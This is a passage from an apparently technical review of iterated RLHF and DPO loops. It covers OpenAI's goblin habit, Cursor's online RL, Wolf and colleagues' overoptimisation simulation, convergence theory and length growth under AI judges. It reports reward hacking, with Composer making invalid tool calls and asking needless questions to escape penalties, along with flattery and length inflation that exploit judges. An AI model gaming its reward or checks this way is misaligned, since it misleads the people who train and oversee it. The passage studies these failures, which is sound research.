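OpenAI has published better evidence of drift for a much less serious trait. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, then rose further with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5.

The investigation led to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

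OpenAI applied that signal only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also describes a second way the habit spread, in which the policy's outputs became supervised fine-tuning examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the words. CharacterFlywheel's emoji habit spread similarly, through conversation histories that the next policy trained on. In both cases, restarting from an earlier checkpoint would not remove the habit, because training on the data would bring it back.

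It is less clear how much of the growth came from this inheritance. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The faulty signal and the contaminated data may therefore both have affected GPT-5.5. Training one model with the signal removed but the data unfiltered would separate their effects. Without that test, three generations of growth are good evidence of drift but don't show that the loop would have amplified the habit on its own.

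ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was unusually easy to track. Once someone suspected it, OpenAI could count the word in past responses without labels or a reward model. Even so, the habit grew through several releases before OpenAI found its source. Sycophancy is harder to count, and OpenAI has not published comparable figures over time for it.

### Cursor's loops of a few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates some of its models several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next. If the loop ran continuously, it would go through 12 to 16 checkpoints a day, about the number of versions CharacterFlywheel produced in a year.

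Tab's loop takes its reward directly from what users do, so it has no reward model that could go out of date. In a simplified version of the scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25. The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

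The training method needs actions sampled from the policy it is updating, and each update changes that policy slightly, so new versions must be released often. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. Jain gives no figures for the checkpoints in between.

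Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and releases it if automated tests show no significant regression. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often.

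Two exploits appeared, both involving actions that escaped a penalty. Composer must call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. On a task it was likely to fail, Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

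The other exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Cursor wanted Composer to ask some questions when a request was ambiguous, but the reward function never penalised asking too many. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fall sharply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

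A zero reward for inaction had worked well for Tab, where making no suggestion is often the right choice. With Composer, it created a drift that nothing within the loop corrected, unlike the swings in the first section's toy example. The drift stopped because Cursor changed the rule, so, as at Meta, the levelling off is not evidence that the loop converges by itself.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live feedback makes reward hacking less likely to go unnoticed because real users complain when a model fails them, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. This argument is reasonable for broken tool calls and missing edits, which programmers notice quickly. It is weaker for faults that users enjoy, as GPT-4o's flattery showed, or that appear months later, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Whether an edit survives briefly after the user sees it is a poor guide to those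 faults.

Updating every few hours keeps the data close to the current policy, which Jackson and colleagues say reduces the risk of over-optimising a behaviour. But a flaw in the reward rule can then affect dozens of updates in a week. The Composer post charts the training score and the editing rate over time, which is more than most companies publish. However, Cursor changed the reward rule, so training scores from before and after the change are not comparable. The A/B figures are totals, so they do not show whether the gains shrank with each update. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which the A/B figures do not cover.

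### How partial disclosure biases the record

A company can report an exploit only after someone notices it, and it usually does so after fixing it. InternLM2's fast path, the goblins and Composer's missing edits all follow this pattern. The published cases may make iterated training look more self-correcting than it is, because they leave out any drift that no one noticed. The published exploits are also conspicuous ones, such as odd words, absurd praise or missing code. A gradual loss of accuracy on rare questions would be much less likely to prompt a blog post.

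Public attention affects how much detail developers publish. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update twice after a failure that millions of people could see. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the first explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more in-depth. OpenAI has not described its other GPT-4o updates in the same detail, so outsiders cannot compare the reward mix in the failed update with those in the updates that worked.

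The fixes also bias the record, because a trait that rises and then falls after a fix can look like an oscillation, as Anthropic's refusals might have. To tell the effect of a fix from an oscillation, a reader would need a dated list of changes to the reward, the data or the guidelines, which companies rarely publish.

Some of the missing numbers would take little work to produce, and *CharacterFlywheel* is a precedent for publishing them. The InternLM2 team's annotators compared responses from several stages of training, so the team could have reported next-batch accuracy and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. These results would have shown whether a patch made for one round still worked in the next, though three rounds would have been too few to establish convergence.

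## Four simulated rounds against a known gold reward, 2025

Developers of production models have no gold reward, so they rely on win rates, engagement and complaints. In a simulation, researchers can use one fixed model as the labeller and score every response with it throughout training. Wolf and colleagues did this over four rounds, in what they describe as the first systematic study of overoptimisation across rounds. They asked whether iterated RLHF resolves overoptimisation, only postpones it, or leads to it again in a different form each time.

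### The simulated loop

Wolf and colleagues adapted the one-round simulation of Coste and colleagues. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and the gold model supplied the preference labels. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, starting each time from the same small language model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out prompts with both the proxy and the gold model.

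| | Coste and colleagues (one round) | Wolf and colleagues (four rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | 7 billion parameters | The same model |
| Proxy reward models | 7, 44 and 1,300 million | 70 and 160 million |
| Policy | 1.4 billion | 410 million |
| Labelled prompts | Up to 46,000 | 1,000 per round |
| Labels flipped at random | None or 25% | None |
| KL penalty λ | Several, including 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.0001 |
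| PPO steps | 3,000 in most runs | 6,000 per round |

The 70-million and 44-million reward models start from the same language model. Coste and colleagues counted its parameters after removing the output layer.

Because the labels contain no noise, a perfect reward model would be 100% accurate in every round, however similar the two responses were. Next-batch accuracy would therefore have been easier to interpret than in Anthropic's and Meta's runs, where the accuracy ceiling falls over the rounds, but Wolf and colleagues do not report it.

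The KL penalty is close to zero. At 200 nats from the SFT policy, its coefficient of 0.0001 lowers a response's score by 0.02 on average, which moves the response's predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 49.5%. Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient 2,000 times as large to remove overoptimisation with the penalty alone. The simulation therefore tests how far refreshing the reward model can limit overoptimisation when little else restrains the policy.

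Wolf and colleagues varied how they combined the preference data from different rounds, how they combined the reward models, and where each round's policy started. They ran most configurations with eight seeds, but used four for the one that restarts from the SFT policy and uses only the latest data and reward model. Four rounds of one configuration took about 35 hours per seed on a single Nvidia A100, plus about 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. Eight seeds therefore take nearly 18 days of processor time, which presumably explains why they used small models.

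### Gold reward against distance, and the discrepancy measure

Wolf and colleagues plot gold reward against KL divergence from the SFT policy. For each round, they pool the checkpoints from all seeds, bin them by KL divergence, and average the gold reward in each bin. The refresh has helped if the next round's curve is higher at the same KL divergence, or starts to fall at a larger one. The high-KL end of each curve is less reliable because only the seeds that reached those values contribute to it.

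This plot suits rounds that all restart from the SFT policy and use the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is not a reliable measure of the amount of optimisation when the methods differ. Wolf and colleagues also plot gold reward against training steps when comparing starting points, which partly avoids the problem.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most because PPO pushes the policy towards them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compare the whole distribution of proxy scores with the whole distribution of gold scores. They first rescale each model's scores to mean zero and variance one, so that two models that differ only in scale and offset count as identical. Then they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistical measure of the distance between two samples:

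MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(p, g)

Here p and p′ are two proxy scores, g and g′ are two gold scores, and k measures similarity, with values near 1 for almost equal scores and near 0 for scores far apart. If proxy and gold scores have the same distribution, a proxy score is on average as similar to a gold score as to another proxy score, and the terms cancel. The more the distributions differ, the larger the result.

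The measure does not depend on which response received which score. Suppose the gold model gives three responses scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the proxy gives them 1, 0 and −1. The proxy ranks every pair wrongly, yet the two sets of scores are identical and the discrepancy is zero. Real proxies are unlikely to be that wrong, but a low discrepancy is still weak evidence that a reward model ranks responses well. In Wolf and colleagues' results, reward models trained only on the latest round's pairs had a consistently low discrepancy in round four, but policies trained against them earned less gold reward than policies trained on pooled data.

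### Pooled data and a fresh start each round

The best results came from training the reward model on all the pairs collected so far and restarting the policy from the SFT policy every round, which is what Anthropic did in 2022. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the policy earned more gold reward at a given distance from the SFT policy.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, the problem the refreshes had to fix. Zero has no special meaning on a reward model's scale, so the size of the fall matters more than the change of sign. By the fourth round, every way of combining the data kept the gold score positive even at high KL divergence, as long as the policy restarted from the SFT policy.

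The first round was probably a weak baseline, because its reward model was trained on only 1,000 pairs, about half the minimum that Gao and colleagues found. With pooling, the reward model had 2,000 pairs in round two and 4,000 in round four, so part of the improvement must come from having more data.

Two other configurations held the number of pairs at 1,000. One used only the latest round's pairs, and the other drew an equal sample from every round. Both improved greatly on round one, so much of the gain came from pairs written by later policies. Pooling did better than either, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and was already ahead in round two. A single round with 4,000 pairs, all written by the SFT policy, would have measured the benefit of fresh responses directly.

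In all four rounds, the discrepancy between proxy and gold scores fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round. The reward model's training pairs in round one all came from the SFT policy, so the policy began to leave the region those pairs covered as soon as training started. In later rounds the pairs also included responses from policies further from the SFT policy, and the discrepancy began to rise later.

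The evidence on Wolf and colleagues' three-way question mostly favours postponement, with a smaller failure each time. They report that a little overoptimisation remained after four rounds whatever the design. They did not test whether it kept returning in different forms. Policies might exploit length in round one, headings in round two and false confidence in round three while the average gold reward rose steadily. Detecting this would require counts of such traits in each round, like those Meta published for CharacterFlywheel.

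### Why gains might flatten after three rounds

Wolf and colleagues report that the gains began to level off after three rounds. They write that the gains "diminish over time" in the paper, but that they "plateau" in the shorter abstract on the conference's site. The difference matters because diminishing gains may still be worth having. Four rounds give only three round-to-round changes, and the claim of a plateau after round three rests on the last one.

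Gains would also be expected to shrink if data were added at a constant rate. Under the rule of Aouad and colleagues described earlier, going from 1,000 pairs to 2,000, then 3,000, then 4,000 would raise the best achievable gain by 4.9%, 2.6% and 1.8%. The rule does not strictly cover repeated training, and the improvement in round two was much larger than 5% at high KL divergence. But the curve could flatten by round four because each extra thousand pairs adds less information, even if the loop is not approaching a fixed point.

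Pooling also slows the loop. New pairs make up half of the reward model's data in round two but only a quarter in round four, so they tend to change the reward model less each round, as at Anthropic.

Slowing can help damp oscillations. In the first section's toy example with k = 1, the trait alternates between 2 and 18 forever. Suppose each round instead responds to the average of all earlier values, much as a reward model trained on pooled pairs would. Starting from 18, the trait moves to 2, then to 10, and stays there. Pooling stops the oscillation at the preferred value, whereas the penalty in that section stopped it at about 12.7. If real loops behave at all like the toy, pooling would damp oscillations as well as supply more data.

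Wolf and colleagues report no oscillation in any configuration. The risk is highest when each reward model is trained only on the latest pairs, because the model could forget an exploit once the policy stopped using it, and the next policy could rediscover it. That configuration improved too, but a slow cycle would be hard to see with four seeds and four rounds.

Combining the reward models took less compute than pooling the data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models trained so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did much better, and came close to pooled data by round four. Taking the lowest score is sensitive to differences in scale,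 because reward models from different rounds don't share a common zero. If one model scores every response 3 points lower than the others do, its score will nearly always be the lowest.

### Continuing from the previous policy

Restarting from the SFT policy throws away the previous round's policy training. Wolf and colleagues tried keeping it. One option was simply to continue from the last policy. Another was to start from a blend of weights:

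start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k−1 + η × end of round k−1

Each round starts from the last policy when η is 1 and from the SFT policy when η is 0. In these configurations, the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of the current round, so the reference moves with the policy, as it did in CharacterFlywheel.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training moves the weights one unit in the same direction. Policies that restart end every round at 1, and policies that continue from the previous round end at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Blended policies with η = 0.5 end at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so they keep drifting, but at half the speed.

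Continuing from the previous round's policy gave the worst results in the study. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in round two and did not recover, and their mean gold reward was at or below zero in rounds three and four. Policies that used the same equal sampling of pairs but restarted from the SFT policy improved every round, so the difference comes from the starting point.

Wolf and colleagues blame the policy's falling entropy. After long optimisation, a policy produces nearly the same response every time, and PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes produces. The sampled data still included pairs from the original SFT policy, so the reward model had probably been trained on better responses, but the policy no longer produced any for it to reward. These SFT pairs weaken the alternative explanation that a collapsed policy produces only bad pairs, from which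 the reward model learns nothing about good responses.

The failure depends on how far each round optimized the policy. Every round ran for 6,000 steps with almost no penalty, which in round one was enough to push policies past their peak gold reward. Stopping at the peak would give the next round a better starting policy, a point Wolf and colleagues also make about early stopping. Anthropic's policies usually stayed below 100 nats.

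Blended starts improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model. They did not catch up with restarting in four rounds, though Wolf and colleagues suspect they might with more. Results were split between seeds, because blending did not recover those that had overoptimised badly. A company that trains one policy per round gets only one seed, so the share of runs that collapse may matter more to it than the mean.

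Wolf and colleagues compare methods mainly on round four because, they write, that round "consistently outperforms previous ones for all algorithms". But policies that continued from the previous round's policy got worse after round two. Perhaps the remark refers to methods that restart from the SFT policy, which it does fit. Comparing at round four measures continued policies near their worst, while comparing at round one would show hardly any difference, since every method starts that round from the same SFT policy.

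The collapse is also the opposite of what Gao and colleagues' early formula would suggest. For a given total distance, the formula predicts that T rounds yield extra gold reward proportional to log T, assuming the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Continued policies did worst even though they come closest to meeting that assumption.

Continuing can work under other conditions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests reference resets, in which training continues but the KL penalty periodically starts measuring from the latest policy. If the reward r never changes and each stage reaches its optimum, every stage multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). The result after i stages is then the same as after one stage with the penalty λ/i, so resetting should be equivalent to weakening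 the penalty on a schedule.

In the experiments, resetting the reference policy did better than the weakened penalty. The proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region the previous stage found to be good. When a 1-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries, more training steps between resets also improved the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. In Wolf and colleagues' runs, the penalty was too weak to keep a policy near its starting point, so resetting the reference could not protect it in this way.

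### When repeated retraining must converge

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues treat iterated RLHF as a case of performative prediction. Besides the performatively stable reward model of the first section, which retraining leaves unchanged, they define a performatively *optimal* one, which has the lowest error when each reward model is judged on the responses it leads to. The two can differ because a stable reward model has the lowest error on its own responses, but another model might lead to responses that are easier to judge.

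Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point under three conditions:

1. The loss is smooth. When the parameters or the training examples change slightly, the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times as much.
2. The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least γ, so it has exactly one minimum.
3. The responses are not too sensitive to the reward model. A change of size δ in the reward model's parameters shifts the distribution of responses by at most εδ.

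In their theorem, the distance to the stable point after each round is at most εβ/γ times the distance before it. If that factor is below 1, the loop converges at a linear rate, meaning that each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. The factor corresponds to k in the toy example, where k = 0.5 halved the overshoot every round.

Wolf and colleagues argue that PPO generally breaks the sensitivity condition. The optimal policy under a KL penalty shows why, because it gives each response a probability proportional to the reference policy's probability times exp(r/λ). Suppose the reference policy writes responses A and B equally often, and a refresh moves B's reward from 0.0005 points below A's to 0.0005 points above it. With λ = 0.0001, the optimal policy goes from writing B 0.7% of the time to writing it 99.3% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it goes only from 49.9% to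 50.1%. A stronger penalty makes the loop less sensitive, but it also holds the policy closer to its reference. With no penalty, the optimal policy switches from never writing B to always writing it, like the threshold that made predictions alternate between 1 and 0 in the first section.

Real training stops well short of that optimum. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how policies respond in practice. They took six policies part-way through reinforcement learning and replaced their reward model with edited versions. Each edit changed how much the reward model valued features such as headings, list markers or a closing summary. They then trained each policy for 200 more steps and compared it with a policy trained against an unedited copy of the reward model.

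Most features responded predictably to changes in reward. Before training, Wang and colleagues forecast that each feature would change in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured across responses to the same prompt. The forecast explained 82% of the change and got the direction right in all 20 cases where the direction was the same for every starting policy. The changes also levelled off at about half the size that the theoretical optimum implies. In one experiment, the long-run response to an increased reward fitted a penalty 0.003 to 0.007 larger than the one applied, as though training had added a hidden penalty. If a hidden penalty of 0.005 had operated in Wolf and colleagues' runs, the refresh in the example above would have moved B only from about 47.5% to 52.5%.

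These results make the loop look less unstable than Wolf and colleagues' argument alone would suggest, but there were exceptions. With two of the eight edited reward models, response length kept growing until 48% of responses in one case and 30% in the other reached the length limit. Wang and colleagues excluded both from the main analysis under a rule fixed in advance, but bounded sensitivity has to hold for every change in the reward model, including rare ones like these. The forecasts of the gap between proxy and gold reward ranked the edits almost perfectly over the first 30 steps (a rank correlation of 0.94), but the ranking had reversed by step 200.

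Strong convexity also fails, although Wolf and colleagues do not discuss it. Adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction unless developers add a penalty on the parameters. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, 2026) checked the condition numerically for a small neural reward model and found that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 checkpoints.

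When a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees convergence, but the loop may still converge. The theorem also assumes that the responses depend only on the current reward model and that each retraining uses only the latest responses. In Wolf and colleagues' study, the configuration with four seeds works this way. Perdomo and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover the study's best configuration, which pools the data, or its worst, which continues from the last policy and so makes the responses depend on the whole history.

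### Stable but wrong

Wolf and colleagues suggest that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised, since it would still perform best on the responses it gives rise to. This holds only if the reward model can represent what the labeller wants. A model with too little capacity can perform better on those responses than any other model of its kind and still score them wrongly.

Gauthier and colleagues analyse an example of this. The true utility peaks at a target point, but the reward model is linear, so its reward keeps increasing in one direction. They describe an equilibrium for an idealised version of the loop in which the policy falls short of the target.

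A larger toy experiment with a neural reward model ran for 4,000 iterations, collecting 5 new samples each time and training on the latest 50. The policy moved towards the target at first, then drifted away. Its path appeared to oscillate in a two-dimensional plot, but the true utility did not. Keeping the latest 500 samples (100 iterations' worth) did not reliably help. Keeping every sample let the policy approach the target, and a much larger reward model (two layers of 256 units instead of 32) largely removed the problem.

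These findings agree with those of Wolf and colleagues on pooled data and larger reward models, though the two settings have almost nothing else in common. Gauthier and colleagues ran 1,000 times as many rounds, but their policy is a point in a ten-dimensional space and generates no text.

The cause they propose is that ordinary policy optimisation treats the reward model as fixed, so it doesn't account for how current responses will change the next reward model. By the time a refresh corrects one overrated kind of response, the policy has shifted to another. Their remedy lowers the reward for responses that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates. The adjustment grows with how strongly retraining on a response would change its own score. Without a gold reward, one can estimate the overrating from the last refresh. If retraining lowered a response's score relative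 to a reference response, the reward model had probably been overrating it.

The test used a language model of about 1 billion parameters and ran for 500 iterations, each training on the best of eight responses to one prompt. On 817 questions designed to elicit false answers, a judge model preferred the corrected policy to the standard one in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties when the correction used the simulated labeller's true preferences. When the correction used an estimate of those preferences, the figure was 55%, and nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

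The experiment compares only final policies, so it is stronger evidence that the correction helps than that the standard loop deteriorates. Gauthier and colleagues also trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limits its capacity, and their toy example suggests that limited capacity makes problems more likely.

### Using old labels better

Pooling gives equal weight to a pair from round one and a pair from round four, although the current policy resembles only one of the policies that wrote them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to pairs the current policy would be likely to write, and retrains the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes. The reward model became more accurate on the current policy's responses without new labels, and the final reward was higher than with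 standard PPO.

Developers may therefore be able to get some of the benefit they attribute to fresh preferences by reweighting the preferences they already have. Reweighting is limited because it cannot supply information about responses that are missing from the data. Comparing a reweighted reward model with a refreshed one in each of Wolf and colleagues' four rounds would show how quickly that limit is reached.

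Another approach is to consult the gold standard during a round instead of between rounds. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that checked a fraction of the policy's responses against a stronger judge and penalized overrated ones. At the same expected penalty, frequent checks with small penalties raised quality as rated by a judge model, while rare checks with large penalties barely changed it. If the same holds for refreshes, many small ones would help more than a few large ones, but Wolf and colleagues did not vary the size or number of their rounds.

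### A labeller that never changes

Wolf and colleagues also use their gold model to measure quality. It is itself a reward model trained on human preferences, so it presumably has flaws, and a proxy that matches it more closely will learn them too. A policy that exploited a flaw shared by both models would appear in the results as progress.

The proxies were 44 to 100 times smaller than the gold model, and nobody knows what ratio best represents the gap between human judgement and a production reward model. Since larger reward models did better, the simulation may overstate the difficulty for companies whose reward models have billions of parameters. Those companies also train much larger policies. Gao and colleagues found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve in a single round, but nobody has shown that it doesn't affect the path over several rounds.

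The simulated labeller's preferences never change, so every old label is still correct in round four. This makes the simulation easier than reality and particularly favours pooling labels across rounds. In Anthropic's project the crowdworkers changed, and Meta rewrote its guidelines for CharacterFlywheel between versions, so some old comparisons may have contradicted what the developers now wanted. If the preferred value in the toy example started at 10 and rose by 1 each round, a reward model fitted equally to all the labels would peak at the average of the values so far, which is 1.5 too low in round four and 4.5 too low in round ten. Using only the latest labels would avoid that lag, though it did worse in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

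## Iterated DPO with AI judges, 2024–2026

Wolf and colleagues kept their labeller fixed but trained new reward models on its labels every round. Many academic loops skip this retraining. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks the best and the worst, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on those pairs. The judge is either a reward model trained beforehand or a language model prompted to score answers. Most of these loops use the same judge in every round, so only the policy changes. If the judge overrates long answers in round one, it will still overrate them in round three, and there are no new human labels to correct the error.

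These loops are inexpensive to run, so small teams use them, and they have produced many of the published round-by-round scores. Another language model usually assigns the scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark most of these studies use, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. GPT-4 Turbo tends to rate long answers higher, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if answer length did not affect the judgement. None of the studies below reports human ratings for each round.

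### The DPO loss

For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), π_ref is a frozen reference policy, and a larger β holds the policy closer to it. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref) in place of a reward model's score, and researchers call that quantity the implicit reward. At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference, both logarithms are zero, and the formula gives each pair a 50% chance. With β = 0.1, the two logarithms must differ by 10 before the figure reaches 73%.

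The reference policy serves the same purpose in DPO as in the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents the SFT policy as the reference. Most iterated versions use the previous round's policy instead, so the constraint limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues for collecting new answers every round. DPO can drive its loss to zero just by making the rejected answers very unlikely. A fixed dataset misses many bad answers, and those can stay as likely as before. If the policy writes the pairs itself, any bad answer it gives often will soon appear in one.

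Fresh answers can help even when the judge stays the same. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for a second round on the same pairs, its length-controlled win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0%, although an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was unharmed. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) held the total number of pairs constant and split them into more or fewer rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave a higher peak and steadier training, up to a point.

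### Answers that keep getting longer

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports three rounds on OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Starling-RM-34B, a public reward model, judged the answers in every round. The first round used existing answers from Nectar, the dataset used to train the judge, and the policy wrote the answers for the other two. Each round started from the previous policy and also used it as the reference.

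| OpenChat-3.5 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 | 6.59 | 13.0% |
| DPO without iteration | 29.6% | 30.4% | | 6.50 | 22.1% |
| Three plain rounds | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 | 6.41 | 18.1% |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 | 7.02 | 20.7% |

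The plain loop's answers ended up four times as long as the original model's and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues write that the loop's length-controlled win rate was 12% by round three, but their results table gives 45.5%. The raw win rate was 57.6%, so the 12% is probably the 12.1-point gap between the raw and length-controlled rates.

Liu and colleagues penalize length by adding α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the expression inside σ in the loss, with lengths in tokens and α = 0.02. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, this term is 2, so at the start of a round the loss already gives the preferred answer an 88% chance of winning, and the pair has little effect on training. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term is −2, and training initially weights the pair about seven times as heavily. They left the penalty out of round one,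 and the average length stayed near 2,000 characters for all three rounds.

With the penalty, the length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then to 50.5%. The loop was still improving when it stopped, though the last gain was smaller than the one before. The plain loop's raw win rate was seven points higher than the penalised loop's, so selecting on that measure alone would have favoured it, even though it scored worse on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two other benchmarks judged by language models. On Arena-Hard, DPO without iteration did better than either loop.

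The model trained in the penalised loop also got worse at school maths problems. Its GSM8K score was 72.0% before training and 73.7%, 66.4% and 65.8% after the three rounds. Meanwhile, the judge's average score for each round's training answers rose from −6.57 to −5.28 to −4.31. The judge never changed, so these averages are comparable across rounds, unlike scores from a refreshed reward model. But the first average is for Nectar's answers, so only the rise from −5.28 to −4.31 reflects a change in the policy's own answers.

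The judge is one of at least two sources of longer answers. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for three rounds on Llama 3 8B and repeated it with a different judge. With their own reward model, trained on a wide mix of public preference data, the final answers averaged 656 tokens on Arena-Hard, and the length-controlled win rate was 31.3%. With UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, the answers averaged 745 tokens and the win rate was 20.7%. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.06 for their model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. Training loss was also lower with UltraRM-13B, which they thought might mean that its preferences were easier to learn.

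The other source of length growth is the choice of answers in the preference pairs. Shen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for one round with PairRM, a small public reward model, as judge. When PairRM ranked answers that other models had written, the trained policy's answers averaged 1,623 characters, about the same as with GPT-4's rankings (1,664). When PairRM ranked the policy's own answers to the same prompts, the average was 2,198. Because the judge was the same, its bias toward longer answers cannot be the only cause of the increase.

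Shen and colleagues think the policy's own answers are too alike. The average similarity between preferred and rejected answers was 0.86 for self-written pairs and 0.64 for pairs from other models. The policy also assigned both answers similar probabilities. Such pairs are hard for a judge to rank, and DPO must increase the probability gap between two answers that barely differ. They suspect this produces oversized updates and long, uninformative answers. The account is plausible, though they did not test it by varying similarity alone. Length grew even though their loop generated new prompts every round, so this drift does not require reused prompts.

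Picking the best of many answers probably makes matters worse, because it favors answers the judge overrates. Chen and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt, and those their judge preferred were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly argues that in mathematics, drawing more samples gives a flawed checker more chances to pass a wrong answer.

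Besides Liu and colleagues, three groups tried to limit length, and all three found side effects:

- Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the judge's score and chose its size so that preferred and rejected answers had equal average length. Doubling that size cut the average answer from 2,109 characters to 876, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 18.9% to 14.4%.
- Shen and colleagues changed the loss so that a pair counts for less when the reference policy thinks the preferred answer unlikely. Long answers tend to be less likely, so this partly works as a length penalty. They paired it with a term that keeps the preferred answers probable, and without that term the probabilities of both answers in a pair fell during training.
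- Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per character from the reward. Answers shrank from 656 tokens to 382 and the length-controlled win rate rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 29.1% to 22.1%.

Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards length and needs a corrected version. They may be right, but some Arena-Hard questions are hard and technical and may need long answers. Because the two benchmarks disagree by this much and there are no human ratings, it is hard to tell whether the answers got better or worse when they got shorter.

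### The drop in the third round

DICE, a method from Chen and colleagues, needs no outside judge. After a round of DPO, it ranks the next round's answers by the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely each answer became. They started with two models already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preferences labelled by GPT-4. For comparison, they ran a loop in which the policy scored its own answers out of 5. Both loops used the same prompts in every round.

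| Length-controlled win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Zephyr 7B | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| DICE, Llama 3 8B | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
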